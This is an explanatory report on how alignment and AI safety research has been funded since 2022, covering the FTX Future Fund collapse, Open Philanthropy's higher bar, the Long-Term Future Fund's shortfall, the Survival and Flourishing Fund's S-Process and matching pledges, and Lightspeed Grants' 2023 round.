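# New funders of technical and theoretical alignment research, 2023 to 2025

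## The funding gap after 2022 and what restoring support would mean

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers policy and testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. AI companies fund some alignment research through their own safety teams, and up to 2022 a few philanthropic donors funded most of the rest. Then one of those donors collapsed and another became more selective, and researchers who lived on small grants had few other places to apply. Funders rarely report alignment separately from the rest of AI safety, so most published totals overstate what alignment researchers received.

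### Who paid up to 2022

The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of the money for the grants it recommends comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of public grant databases last updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million. The median grant was about $257,000, and grants usually went to organisations with staff and accounts.

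The Long-Term Future Fund served people who needed much less money. Anyone could apply at any time, and a small group of mostly part-time evaluators decided which applications to fund. The fund's median AI safety grant was $25,000. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, gives the best baseline for small grants before the newer funders arrived. Over those sixteen months, the evaluators recommended $13.0 million in grants, and the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each. The evaluators accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding those they rejected without a full review. Half of the applicants had an answer within 29 days.

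That works out at roughly $9 million a year. The fund's staff have also given higher figures. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) puts payments for 2022 alone at $12 million. So the earlier level was somewhere between $9 million and $12 million a year, but not all of it went to AI. The fund also supported work on pandemics and gave $200,000 to the founders of a forecasting website. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guesses that two-thirds of the fund's 2023 grants concerned AI safety. If the same share held earlier, the AI part was $6 million to $8 million a year.

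The fund also was not fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which supplied 40% to 45% of its income in 2022, depending on which of the fund's own accounts one uses. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy too.

The third donor was the FTX Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and was gone within a year. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, by the end of 2022, and made grants worth around $100 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. That included $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for alignment theory, a very large grant for that kind of work.

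### What changed

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Fortune, 11 November 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many recipients of money paid after 11 August had to return it.

The field lost tens of millions of dollars a year in existing funding, and far more in expected funding. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year relative to earlier expectations, across all the causes the Future Fund supported. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that Open Philanthropy had predicted tens of billions in eventual grants from the Future Fund, and that the collapse more than halved its estimate of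 future philanthropic money for work on global catastrophes. These larger figures explain why other donors changed their plans so sharply, but they are a poor benchmark for recovery because no researcher ever received that money.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped. In November it paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which is aimed at humanity's long-run future and was the category in which it then placed AI safety. It also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund support, but warned them that its standard for funding would rise.

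In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained the new standard in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, placing one grant above another if they would choose to keep it over the other. They then divided the ranking into tiers and worked out what yearly spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years. On that basis, they decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth tier under some conditions. About 40% of the past funding had gone to the top four tiers, and about 70% to the top five. Karnofsky took 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify.

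He also expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost Future Fund support. An applicant near the margin who might have won a grant in early 2022 now had to compete with those projects. The published percentages do not show whether theoretical work ranked lower than experimental work.

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money as applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar for grants to a level that would have excluded 28% of those it had made earlier that year. On 3 July 2023 it held $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar.

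In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the fund with an offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organisations wanted the fund to become more independent. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp expected ordinary donations of about $120,000 a month. Matching would raise that to $360,000, still short of the $1 million a month that the fund believed it could spend well.

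A public appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the fund by 13 September, or $3.3 million after matching, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December. But the fund's payments did not return to their earlier level. It granted $6.67 million in 2023. A comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the 2024 total at $5.4 million, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from 2026, lists the fund at about $3 million and warns of delays while it is "in a transitional period".

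Open Philanthropy stopped funding parts of some organisations' work. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million supported LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, a final payment to give it time to find other donors or wind that work down.

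That eighth of the total probably had a larger effect on other people's funding than its size suggests, because Lightcone's other work included Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give to this field. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* that he stopped developing the programme in substantial part because of the cut. By his account, Open Philanthropy refused funding after six months of delay without asking how much the work would cost. Habryka is a severe critic of Open Philanthropy, and this is his side of the dispute, but Moskovitz, replying to him, accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time.

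In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one area. It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, and made the decision itself, bypassing Open Philanthropy's staff. Neither organisation's announcement listed the sub-causes, so it is hard to know how much theoretical work the decision affected, if any. In October 2025, Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it had closed, including research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. Still, cutting a few per cent of a donor's budget can eliminate all the funding for a small field that relies on that donor alone. Open Philanthropy described the reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

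### Theoretical, technical and independent work

Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, proofs or formal models rather than experiments on existing AI systems. One branch, agent foundations, studies goals, beliefs and decisions in idealised agents. An example of theoretical work is Vanessa Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda", which uses the mathematics of learning to study how an AI system could come to act as people want. The Long-Term Future Fund gave her $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, paid the other half.

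People in the field often call all alignment work "technical" to distinguish it from policy. The term also has a narrower sense that contrasts with theory and covers experiments and engineering on existing AI systems. The same fund gave $195,000 to Jessica Rumbelow's Leap Laboratories to build tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

An independent researcher has no post at a university, company or established non-profit, and usually lives on short grants. The term doesn't specify the kind of research. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher doing technical work, received $50,000 to look for the internal mechanisms of a decision transformer, a type of model that learns to choose actions from records of past behaviour. Kosoy's work was theoretical, but an institution funded half of her pay.

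The evaluators' notes on these grants, which Bergal and colleagues published, help explain why theory is hard to fund. Matthew Gray, who assessed Leap Laboratories, considered it one of the chief benefits of interpretability that others can easily verify and replicate the results. Rumbelow had already helped discover odd strings of text that made language models misbehave, and anyone with access to a model could check this. Habryka, who assessed Kosoy, had no standard test that scores a theory of this sort. He had read little of her central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a straightforward way, so he relied on favourable references and on the understanding she showed in other online discussions.

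Evaluators can have doubts about experiments too, but they can at least say what those doubts are. Thomas Larsen recommended $167,480 for a team extending a method that searches a language model's internal activity for a direction corresponding to truth. He thought the method might help detect deception but would fail once developers trained a model against the detector. The team could answer that specific objection. Habryka, by contrast, could only guess at the effect of Kosoy's work, and he warned readers not to trust his guess much.

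A newcomer with a difficult manuscript and no referees is in a much weaker position than she was. The fund paid her despite the obstacle, and Habryka also approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, whose research directions he had long disagreed with, because Turner kept finding more in them than Habryka expected. But both researchers had a record by then and people willing to vouch for them. Evaluators are also scarce. In 2023 Caleb Parikh, who writes as calebp, was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which houses the Long-Term Future Fund, and he reported trouble hiring people to judge grants.

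Funding individuals presents a different difficulty because there is no institution to receive the money. A university or charity already has accounts, a payroll and someone who answers for the spending. A person without an institution may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the grant on their behalf. Otherwise the funder must do this work itself, and Linch and calebp mention the trouble of following non-profit law in several countries. Small grants also take up evaluators' time, since at the median sizes above, a funder must assess about ten applications to the Long-Term Future Fund to give out as much money as one Open Philanthropy grant.

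Some of the reluctance is also a considered judgement. Larsen encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations because he thought people generally get more done there than alone. He supported the grant because those jobs were scarce.

### Four tests of restored support

"Restored" could mean several things, and a funder can pass on one count while failing badly on another.

Yearly funding should be compared with what donors actually paid before 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave $9 million to $12 million a year for small projects and the Future Fund gave about $32 million for AI safety in half a year. AI safety funding as a whole is already well above that level, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million in 2025. The more important question is whether funding for theory and small grants has recovered. Even if it returned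 to its earlier amount, it would cover a smaller share of applicants, because more than twice as many people now apply.

Restoring support for theory would mean funding work whose main product is a definition, a proof or a formal model. Total funding can rise while such work gets nothing. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents. None of that money was for proofs, though it was at least twice the total the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in a year.

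One test of restored support is whether someone without an employer can apply, receive the money and get an answer before their savings run out. The figures to improve on are the Long-Term Future Fund's 37.4% acceptance rate and median response time of 29 days. Demand was clear in 2023, when Lightspeed Grants received around 600 requests in a single round.

Before 2023, a researcher could return to a funder for further grants. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Turner in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 it paid for a team he led and approved a full year's stipend. It had given Kosoy a similar sum in late 2020. A newer funder meets the standard of continuity if the people it supports can get a second and a third grant, from it or from another funder.

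## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: how evaluators' judgements are turned into grants

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, increased his giving to alignment research while other donors were cutting back. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose rounds came to about $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023. The fund has run since 2019, so it is an expanded funder rather than a new one. It allocates grants by an unusual method called the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"). Several evaluators state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm uses these values to divide the money.

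The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the evaluation of applications and publishes recommendations, but others make the grants. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded about $1.5 million of the recommended grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company whose main client is Tallinn, makes the grants to businesses.

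### Applications and Speculation Grants

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund fill in one online form, which the fund accepts all year. Charities and companies can apply directly, but independent researchers must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on their behalf, before they apply. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, lists $258,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure on behalf of John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research.

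The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that one person can approve before the round ends and that counts against the final award. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people, called Speculators, had a combined budget of roughly $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million when the program began. The AI researcher Andrew Critch designed the scheme with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone. Most applicants hear back within a month. Once a Speculator approves a charity's request, the money usually arrives within about 20 business days, though checks by the intermediary that holds the donor's money can add one to three months.

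An application also needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main evaluation. An evaluator can bring in an application without one, but this is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure leaves out nearly all the applications the Speculators turned down, so it is not an acceptance rate.

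According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, each Speculator's budget rises or falls with the value the S-Process later assigns to their grants. A Speculator therefore has some reason to pass over a difficult piece of mathematics if they expect the evaluators to dismiss it.

Some Speculators back projects that the evaluators value much less. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received Speculation Grants of $260,000 in the 2024 round and $235,000 in the 2025 round, but the evaluators recommended only $53,000 and $85,000. When this happens, the recipient keeps the larger sum. Across all recipients, such excess payments totalled $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025.

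### How the algorithm divides the money

The fund calls the evaluators in the main round Recommenders. It draws up a list of candidates with Tallinn, and it invited six in late 2023 and twelve in each of the next two years. Each Recommender must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but can choose which ones to study closely. The field is small, so many Recommenders know the applicants. Under the 2021 rules, a Recommender with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it.

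For each application, a Recommender sets a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do once the project has received a given amount. The curve falls because a project spends its first money on what it needs most. In 2021, Recommenders defined each curve with three inputs: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between them.

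Suppose a Recommender values the first dollar to a project at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If the Recommender's share of the budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth 5, the project gets $100,000. If the Recommender had believed the project could use $400,000, and still valued the first dollar at 10, the grant would have been $200,000.

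Applicants therefore benefit from making a credible case for a large budget, which a mathematician who needs one salary and no computing power will struggle to do. The Recommender can correct for this by keeping the curve high until the salary is covered, but only if they think to do so.

The algorithm distributes the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the Recommenders take turns. On each turn, the algorithm gives the next step of money to the project with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves. The added money moves the project down every Recommender's curve before the next turn.

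The algorithm can run at any time, so the Recommenders can see a provisional list of grants long before they finish. They meet to discuss it, and choose which disagreements to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. Afterwards they revise their curves and run the algorithm again. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn also sets curves for the Recommenders, which represent how much he values letting each of them direct one more dollar. A Recommender whose judgement he trusts more therefore controls a larger share of the budget. In one 2021 round, the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

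Tallinn is free to ignore the S-Process's recommendations, adjust the final amounts and make grants of his own. In late 2023 the Recommenders supported giving $223,000 to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own decision.

The curves extend beyond the available budget, so the fund can also estimate where more money would go. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million would be distributed. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger. Other donors can use these figures to decide what to fund beyond Tallinn's grants.

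### Why one strong advocate is enough

A small example shows the effect of taking turns. Two Recommenders control $100,000 each and are considering two projects, each of which could use $200,000. For simplicity, the value of giving a project another dollar stays the same however much it has already received.

| Value per dollar | First Recommender | Second Recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
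| Project A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Project B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On every turn, the first Recommender's money goes to A and the second's goes to B, so each project receives $100,000. If the algorithm averaged the scores first, B would average 5 and A would average 4, so B would receive the whole $200,000.

The fund designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and it warns that the recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

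If the first Recommender is right about A, the $100,000 spent on it does 800,000 units of good, compared with 500,000 if the money had gone to B. If the second Recommender is right, it does none. Funding A is the better choice only if the first Recommender has more than a 62.5% chance of being right. Averaging is therefore the better rule when two evaluators are equally reliable and know the same things.

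Evaluators rarely know the same things, though. A score of zero could come from someone who studied the project and found a flaw, or from someone who skimmed it and could not follow it. This problem is serious for theory, as Habryka's trouble assessing Vanessa Kosoy's work showed. When scores are averaged, every evaluator who cannot follow a proof may lower the project's score, but when evaluators take turns, the project needs only one who can follow it.

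The discussions should help distinguish the two kinds of zero, since a Recommender who has found a real flaw can explain it to the project's advocate. But if the advocate is not persuaded, the other Recommenders cannot block the grant and can only disown it publicly. In 2025, at least two Recommenders disowned a recommendation of $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation stood.

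An advocate can direct only their own share of the budget, which limits the damage one person can do. The fund does not generally track what recipients do after a grant, so it has no routine way to learn whether advocates are right often enough to meet a threshold like the 62.5% in the example. It also gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback, so a theorist whom nobody championed cannot tell whether the Recommenders found a mistake or read only the first page.

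### Tracks and the synthetic mean Recommender

Two changes in 2024 affected whose enthusiasm for a project counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its twelve Recommenders into three tracks (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Six were in the Main Track, which continued the earlier rounds. Three were in the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people, and three were in the Freedom Track, which focuses on concerns about AI concentrating power in a few hands. Applicants can flag a project for either specialised track, but every Recommender can fund any eligible application.

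The fund also added a synthetic mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the real Recommenders' curves, weighted equally. In the example above, its values would be 4 for A and 5 for B, and its whole share would go to B. Its share was $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total each year. This reserves some money for projects that many Recommenders like but few put first. In 2025, FAR AI, a research non-profit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this share.

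By contrast, the 2025 recommendation for PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which supports theoretical researchers, came almost entirely from one track. Freedom Track Recommenders contributed $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000, and the Main Track contributed the other $12,000. The Fairness Track and the synthetic mean Recommender contributed nothing. At most three of the twelve Recommenders were therefore responsible for almost 99% of the money. The Freedom Track also accounted for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

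These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Each time a Freedom Track Recommender put money into PIBBSS, PIBBSS moved down everyone else's curves. A Main Track Recommender who also liked PIBBSS could have funded other projects because PIBBSS already had a million dollars. The synthetic mean Recommender's zero could have the same explanation. The published split shows whose share of the budget paid for a project, but it is only weak evidence of what the other Recommenders thought.

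The size of a grant depends on its advocate's share of the budget as well as their enthusiasm. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat in the Freedom Track in both 2024 and 2025, with a third Recommender whom the fund did not name. In 2024 the three directed $3.29 million. PIBBSS, which was recommended for $186,000 in late 2023, was not on the published list in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had only $54,000.

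In 2025 the track directed $13.99 million, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had budgeted $2 million to $4 million for it. It directed about $4.7 million per Recommender, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. The fund reported the excess without explaining it. Tallinn may have given these Recommenders more weight, or changed the amounts at the end.

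The track names indicate little about what the money was for. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million in 2025, a small fraction of what the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed. The fund noted that Recommenders had crossed between tracks so often that the distinctions had lost much of their meaning.

All this makes it hard for recipients to predict whether they will get a second grant. The fund tells them to apply again from the beginning and warns that past support does not guarantee more, because the Recommenders and rules change. Theorists can therefore lose support without having done anything wrong, or find an advocate the year after being rejected.

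### Matching Pledges

PIBBSS's $1,014,000 consisted of a $20,000 Speculation Grant and a $994,000 Matching Pledge, money that Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises outside donations. PIBBSS would receive one dollar for each dollar it raised from others by 30 June 2026. The fund introduced these pledges in 2025, and they made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million it recommended that year.

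The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes an optional matching scheme for applicants. Those who take part specify a basic sum they want unconditionally, a target for outside donations, a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. The largest possible pledge is the target multiplied by the rate.

Suppose a group asks for a basic sum of $50,000 and hopes to raise $100,000 at a rate of 1. If the S-Process recommends $200,000, the first $50,000 is an ordinary grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and the last $50,000 is an ordinary grant again.

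Accepting these conditions gives a project higher priority for funding. The algorithm first allocates the budget as if there were no pledges. For each project, it then uses the Recommenders' curves to calculate the value of the resulting award alone, and the value of the award plus the outside donations that the pledge should bring in. The project's "leverage multiplier" is the second value divided by the first. The algorithm multiplies every Recommender's curve for the project by this number and then allocates the budget again.

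In the simplest case, the whole award is a pledge, the group is certain to raise everything it needs, and each extra dollar is worth as much to the group as the last. The multiplier is then 1 + 1/r, where r is the matching rate. It is 1.25 at a rate of 4, 2 at a rate of 1, and 5 at a rate of 0.25, where Tallinn adds 25 cents to each outside dollar. Real multipliers are lower because extra money becomes less valuable and the algorithm accounts for pledges that groups fail to claim in full.

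Even a moderate multiplier can undo the protection that taking turns gives to an unpopular project. In the earlier example, the first Recommender preferred A to B by 8 to 5. If B has donors ready to give and a multiplier of 2, the algorithm treats B as worth 10 to that Recommender. A then loses the support of its only advocate, even though nobody has changed their mind about the quality of either project.

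This is a problem for groups with few other donors, which includes much of theoretical alignment research. They can decline to take part, but then they compete with a multiplier of 1 against groups with higher multipliers. Or they can ask for a generous rate. At a rate of 4, a group needs only $25,000 in donations to claim $100,000, but it gets only a small boost from the algorithm in return.

In 2025, 22 of the 29 recipients with published pledges chose a rate of 1, and only two chose a higher rate. Four, including FAR AI and Lightcone, chose 0.25. To claim the full $8.83 million pledged, the 29 groups would have had to raise about $15.4 million in total, of which the four groups that chose 0.25 needed to raise about $9.1 million.

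A small pledge can be awkward to collect because the fund pays out only when a group has earned at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that studies competition between AI developers, had a pledge of $26,000. It told potential donors that it had to raise $10,000 before it could claim any of the pledge, and that the full match would fund its team for seven months.

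The rules also do not count Tallinn, or any organisation he funds, as an outside donor. Read strictly, this could exclude a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, because in late 2023 the S-Process recommended that Tallinn give that fund $564,000. A theorist might then be unable to use a grant from their most likely alternative donor to claim the match.

Well-connected groups can claim their match more easily. A donation can count even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. An organisation already expecting a large foundation grant could therefore claim its match without finding any new donors. Applicants may exclude a regular donor from the match to push themselves to find others, but the fund does not require it.

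There is still a good case for the pledges. The years after 2022 showed how vulnerable a field is when it depends on a few donors, and a group that finds ten new supporters is safer than one that depends on Tallinn alone. A matching offer can also succeed in raising money, as Open Philanthropy's did for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, though that fund was already well known. A new group working on a branch of mathematics that few donors understand may first need an ordinary grant to produce something it can show them.

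### How much money, and for which causes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for every round up to 2024. The figures below are the sums of each year's rounds, followed by the 2025 total.

| Year | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $32.7 million | Two rounds, without the $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants recommended |
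| 2024 | $24.0 million | A general round of $19.86 million and a $4.1 million round for AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round, including about $9.7 million in Matching Pledges |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 include Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations. The 2024 hardware round funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into or around AI chips that could help people verify or limit how the chips are used.

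By these totals, 2025 was the fund's largest year unless Lightspeed is included in 2023. Without the Matching Pledges, the 2025 total is about $25 million, little more than in 2024 and well below 2023. Most of the apparent growth from 2024 to 2025 was money that recipients could get only by finding other donors.

The fund does not sort its recommendations by cause, but most recipients are easy to classify. In 2025 about $29 million, or 86% of the money, went to work on AI, and about $2.6 million to biosecurity. The remaining $2.3 million or so went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. By a rougher count, about $15 million went to AI in 2024, $0.6 million to biosecurity and $2.7 million to other work. The record for 2023 is less complete, but three biosecurity groups received $1.44 million of the $9.16 million that the S-Process recommended in the second half of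 the year.

The AI figure covers far more than alignment research. In 2025 it included $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The largest recommendation, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, which is known for its forecasts of AI progress. Theoretical alignment research received a much smaller share.

### The 2026 rounds

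The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and to spread it over more causes. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. These three tracks form the Main Round, the round open to alignment research in general.

The other $6 million to $12 million was for three new "theme rounds", on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (technology for improving people's bodies and minds). Tallinn funds all three rounds, and each has its own Recommenders, whom the fund selects for their knowledge of the subject. The fund hoped to reach organisations that earlier rounds had not supported.

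The top of the Main Round's estimated budget, $28 million, is less than the fund recommended in 2025. However, the fund exceeded its estimated range in both 2024 ($5 million to $15 million) and 2025 ($10 million to $20 million).

Applications for the Main Round closed on 22 April 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund scheduled recommendations for September and payments between then and the end of the year. For the theme rounds, it scheduled recommendations by the end of November and payments by the end of March 2027.

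On that timetable, a researcher who applied to the Main Round just before the deadline would wait more than four months for a decision and possibly eight months for the money. The Long-Term Future Fund's median time to a decision had earlier been 29 days. An independent researcher with no salary would need a Speculation Grant to cover the wait, and these grants vary widely in size. In 2025 Wentworth had one of $200,000, while the Agent Foundations Field Network, a group in the same branch of research, had one of $20,000.

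## Lightspeed Grants: one fast round for individuals and small projects

In June 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to answer applicants faster than the Survival and Flourishing Fund could. Oliver Habryka, who ran it, had evaluated grants for more than five years at that fund and at the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought application forms were needlessly complicated and answers could take months. Donors also tended to wait to see whether someone else would pay first, which he called "donor-chicken". These delays hurt small projects most, since someone who wants to try an idea for a month may have to wait several months to start.

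### A short form and a quick answer

Lightcone began with a budget of $5 million, mainly from Jaan Tallinn, and invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million. It expected the form to take one or two hours and held weekly online sessions for people likely to put it off. Applicants could edit their answers after submitting them. Lightcone and the donors picked about five evaluators for their general judgement and their contacts, and these evaluators would decide on the applications. Lightcone promised everyone an answer within 60 days, by around the start of August.

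Individuals could apply without first finding a charity to receive the money. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed arranged a fiscal sponsor for applicants after they won a grant, through Hack Club Bank. Grantees could use the money as an ordinary salary if their work benefited the public clearly enough to satisfy the US tax authorities. Habryka warned that sending money to some countries, including Russia, would be hard.

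Applicants who needed money urgently could tick a box for a "venture grant" and hear back within 14 days. These were the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants under another name. The same Speculators made them from the same budgets, because Lightcone had not had time to set up its own group.

The main round used a version of the S-Process. Each evaluator ranked projects by the value of further funding, and the algorithm calculated what each would fund alone. When several evaluators chose the same project, they split the cost. If four evaluators each wanted to give a project $1,000, the project got $1,000, and each evaluator paid $250 and got $750 back to spend on the next project on their list. The algorithm repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. A project still needed only one supporter to get funded, but an evaluator whose choices no one else shared paid the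 full cost of each and so could fund fewer projects.

Splitting costs also tempts evaluators to leave a popular project off their lists and let colleagues pay for it. Habryka told Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that his safeguard is to have the donor decide last, after seeing each evaluator's reasoning. The donor can then give less money to any evaluator who seems to be gaming the system, but nobody can get a final answer until the donor decides.

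In a comment on the launch, Ian David Moss said he was confused about how Lightspeed related to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two had the same main donor and nearly the same method, and one fund's Speculators supplied the other's quick grants. Speed was the only large difference he could see.

Habryka accepted most of this and called Lightspeed a kind of spin-off. He said it would give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute money, and that it would differ much more from the fund in later rounds, when its own people would make the quick grants. He also pointed out that none of Lightspeed's evaluators had taken part in the fund's last round or would take part in the next, so it was well worth applying to both.

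That last point was a good answer for applicants, because one enthusiastic evaluator was enough and five new readers gave them five more chances. Unfamiliar theories need those chances more than most projects do. But it did not reduce the field's dependence on one donor. Lightcone had hoped to attract new donors, and one commenter thought a central appeal could raise at least $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which published the results at Tallinn's request, lists him as the source of all the money Lightspeed awarded.

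### Six hundred requests

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Habryka reported that applicants asked for around $150 million by default and could have used at most $350 million. He personally found $15 million to $20 million of projects that met the standard he had used at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and guessed that with more time he would find another $5 million to $10 million. He expected Lightspeed to distribute only $5 million to $10 million.

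The $15 million to $20 million figure is more useful because Habryka was applying a standard from before money became scarce. If he was right, good projects were going unfunded for lack of money, and an application that took a few hours was enough to find them. But this was one evaluator's judgement, made quickly across hundreds of proposals in several fields. The other evaluators had their own preferences, so subtracting what Lightspeed eventually paid from this figure does not give the remaining shortfall.

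The request totals are much weaker evidence. Applicants chose the amounts, and a form that takes two hours attracts people who would never have completed a longer one. The average default request was about $250,000, so much of the total probably came from organisations with staff. Many applicants were also asking other funders for money. When someone waiting to hear from the Long-Term Future Fund asked whether to apply to Lightspeed too and cancel one request later, Habryka said that seemed reasonable. Adding the two funds' requests would count such people twice.

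### What Lightspeed recommended

The evaluators recommended 95 awards worth $9.62 million, nearly twice the original budget. This was about one award for every six requests and 6% of the total default amount applicants had requested. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund had earlier accepted more than a third of its applications.

| Size of award | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 28 | $0.33 million |
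| $25,000 to $99,999 | 38 | $2.22 million |
| $100,000 or more | 29 | $7.07 million |

The median award was $54,900, about twice the Long-Term Future Fund's median for AI safety. Most of the money went to the larger awards, including $472,577 for FAR AI and $401,627 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

About half the awards have a person's surname in their title. These range from $1,000 for "Hiremath Interpretability Tools" to $404,200 for "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation", and include $266,000 for "Payor Alignment Research" and $100,400 for "Jha Agent Foundations Research". The people named did not always work independently. "Gleave Alignment Summit", for example, was an event whose organiser ran FAR AI. Lightspeed also paid for campaigning, with $20,000 for PauseAI and $88,900 for another group seeking a moratorium on AI development. A few awards had little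 to do with AI, such as $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition.

Lightcone split the awards into two tranches, of about $5.67 million and $3.95 million. Habryka later recalled that extra money arrived after the first decisions and that the evaluators reversed some rejections. The 27 awards that appear only in the second tranche probably include the reversed rejections.

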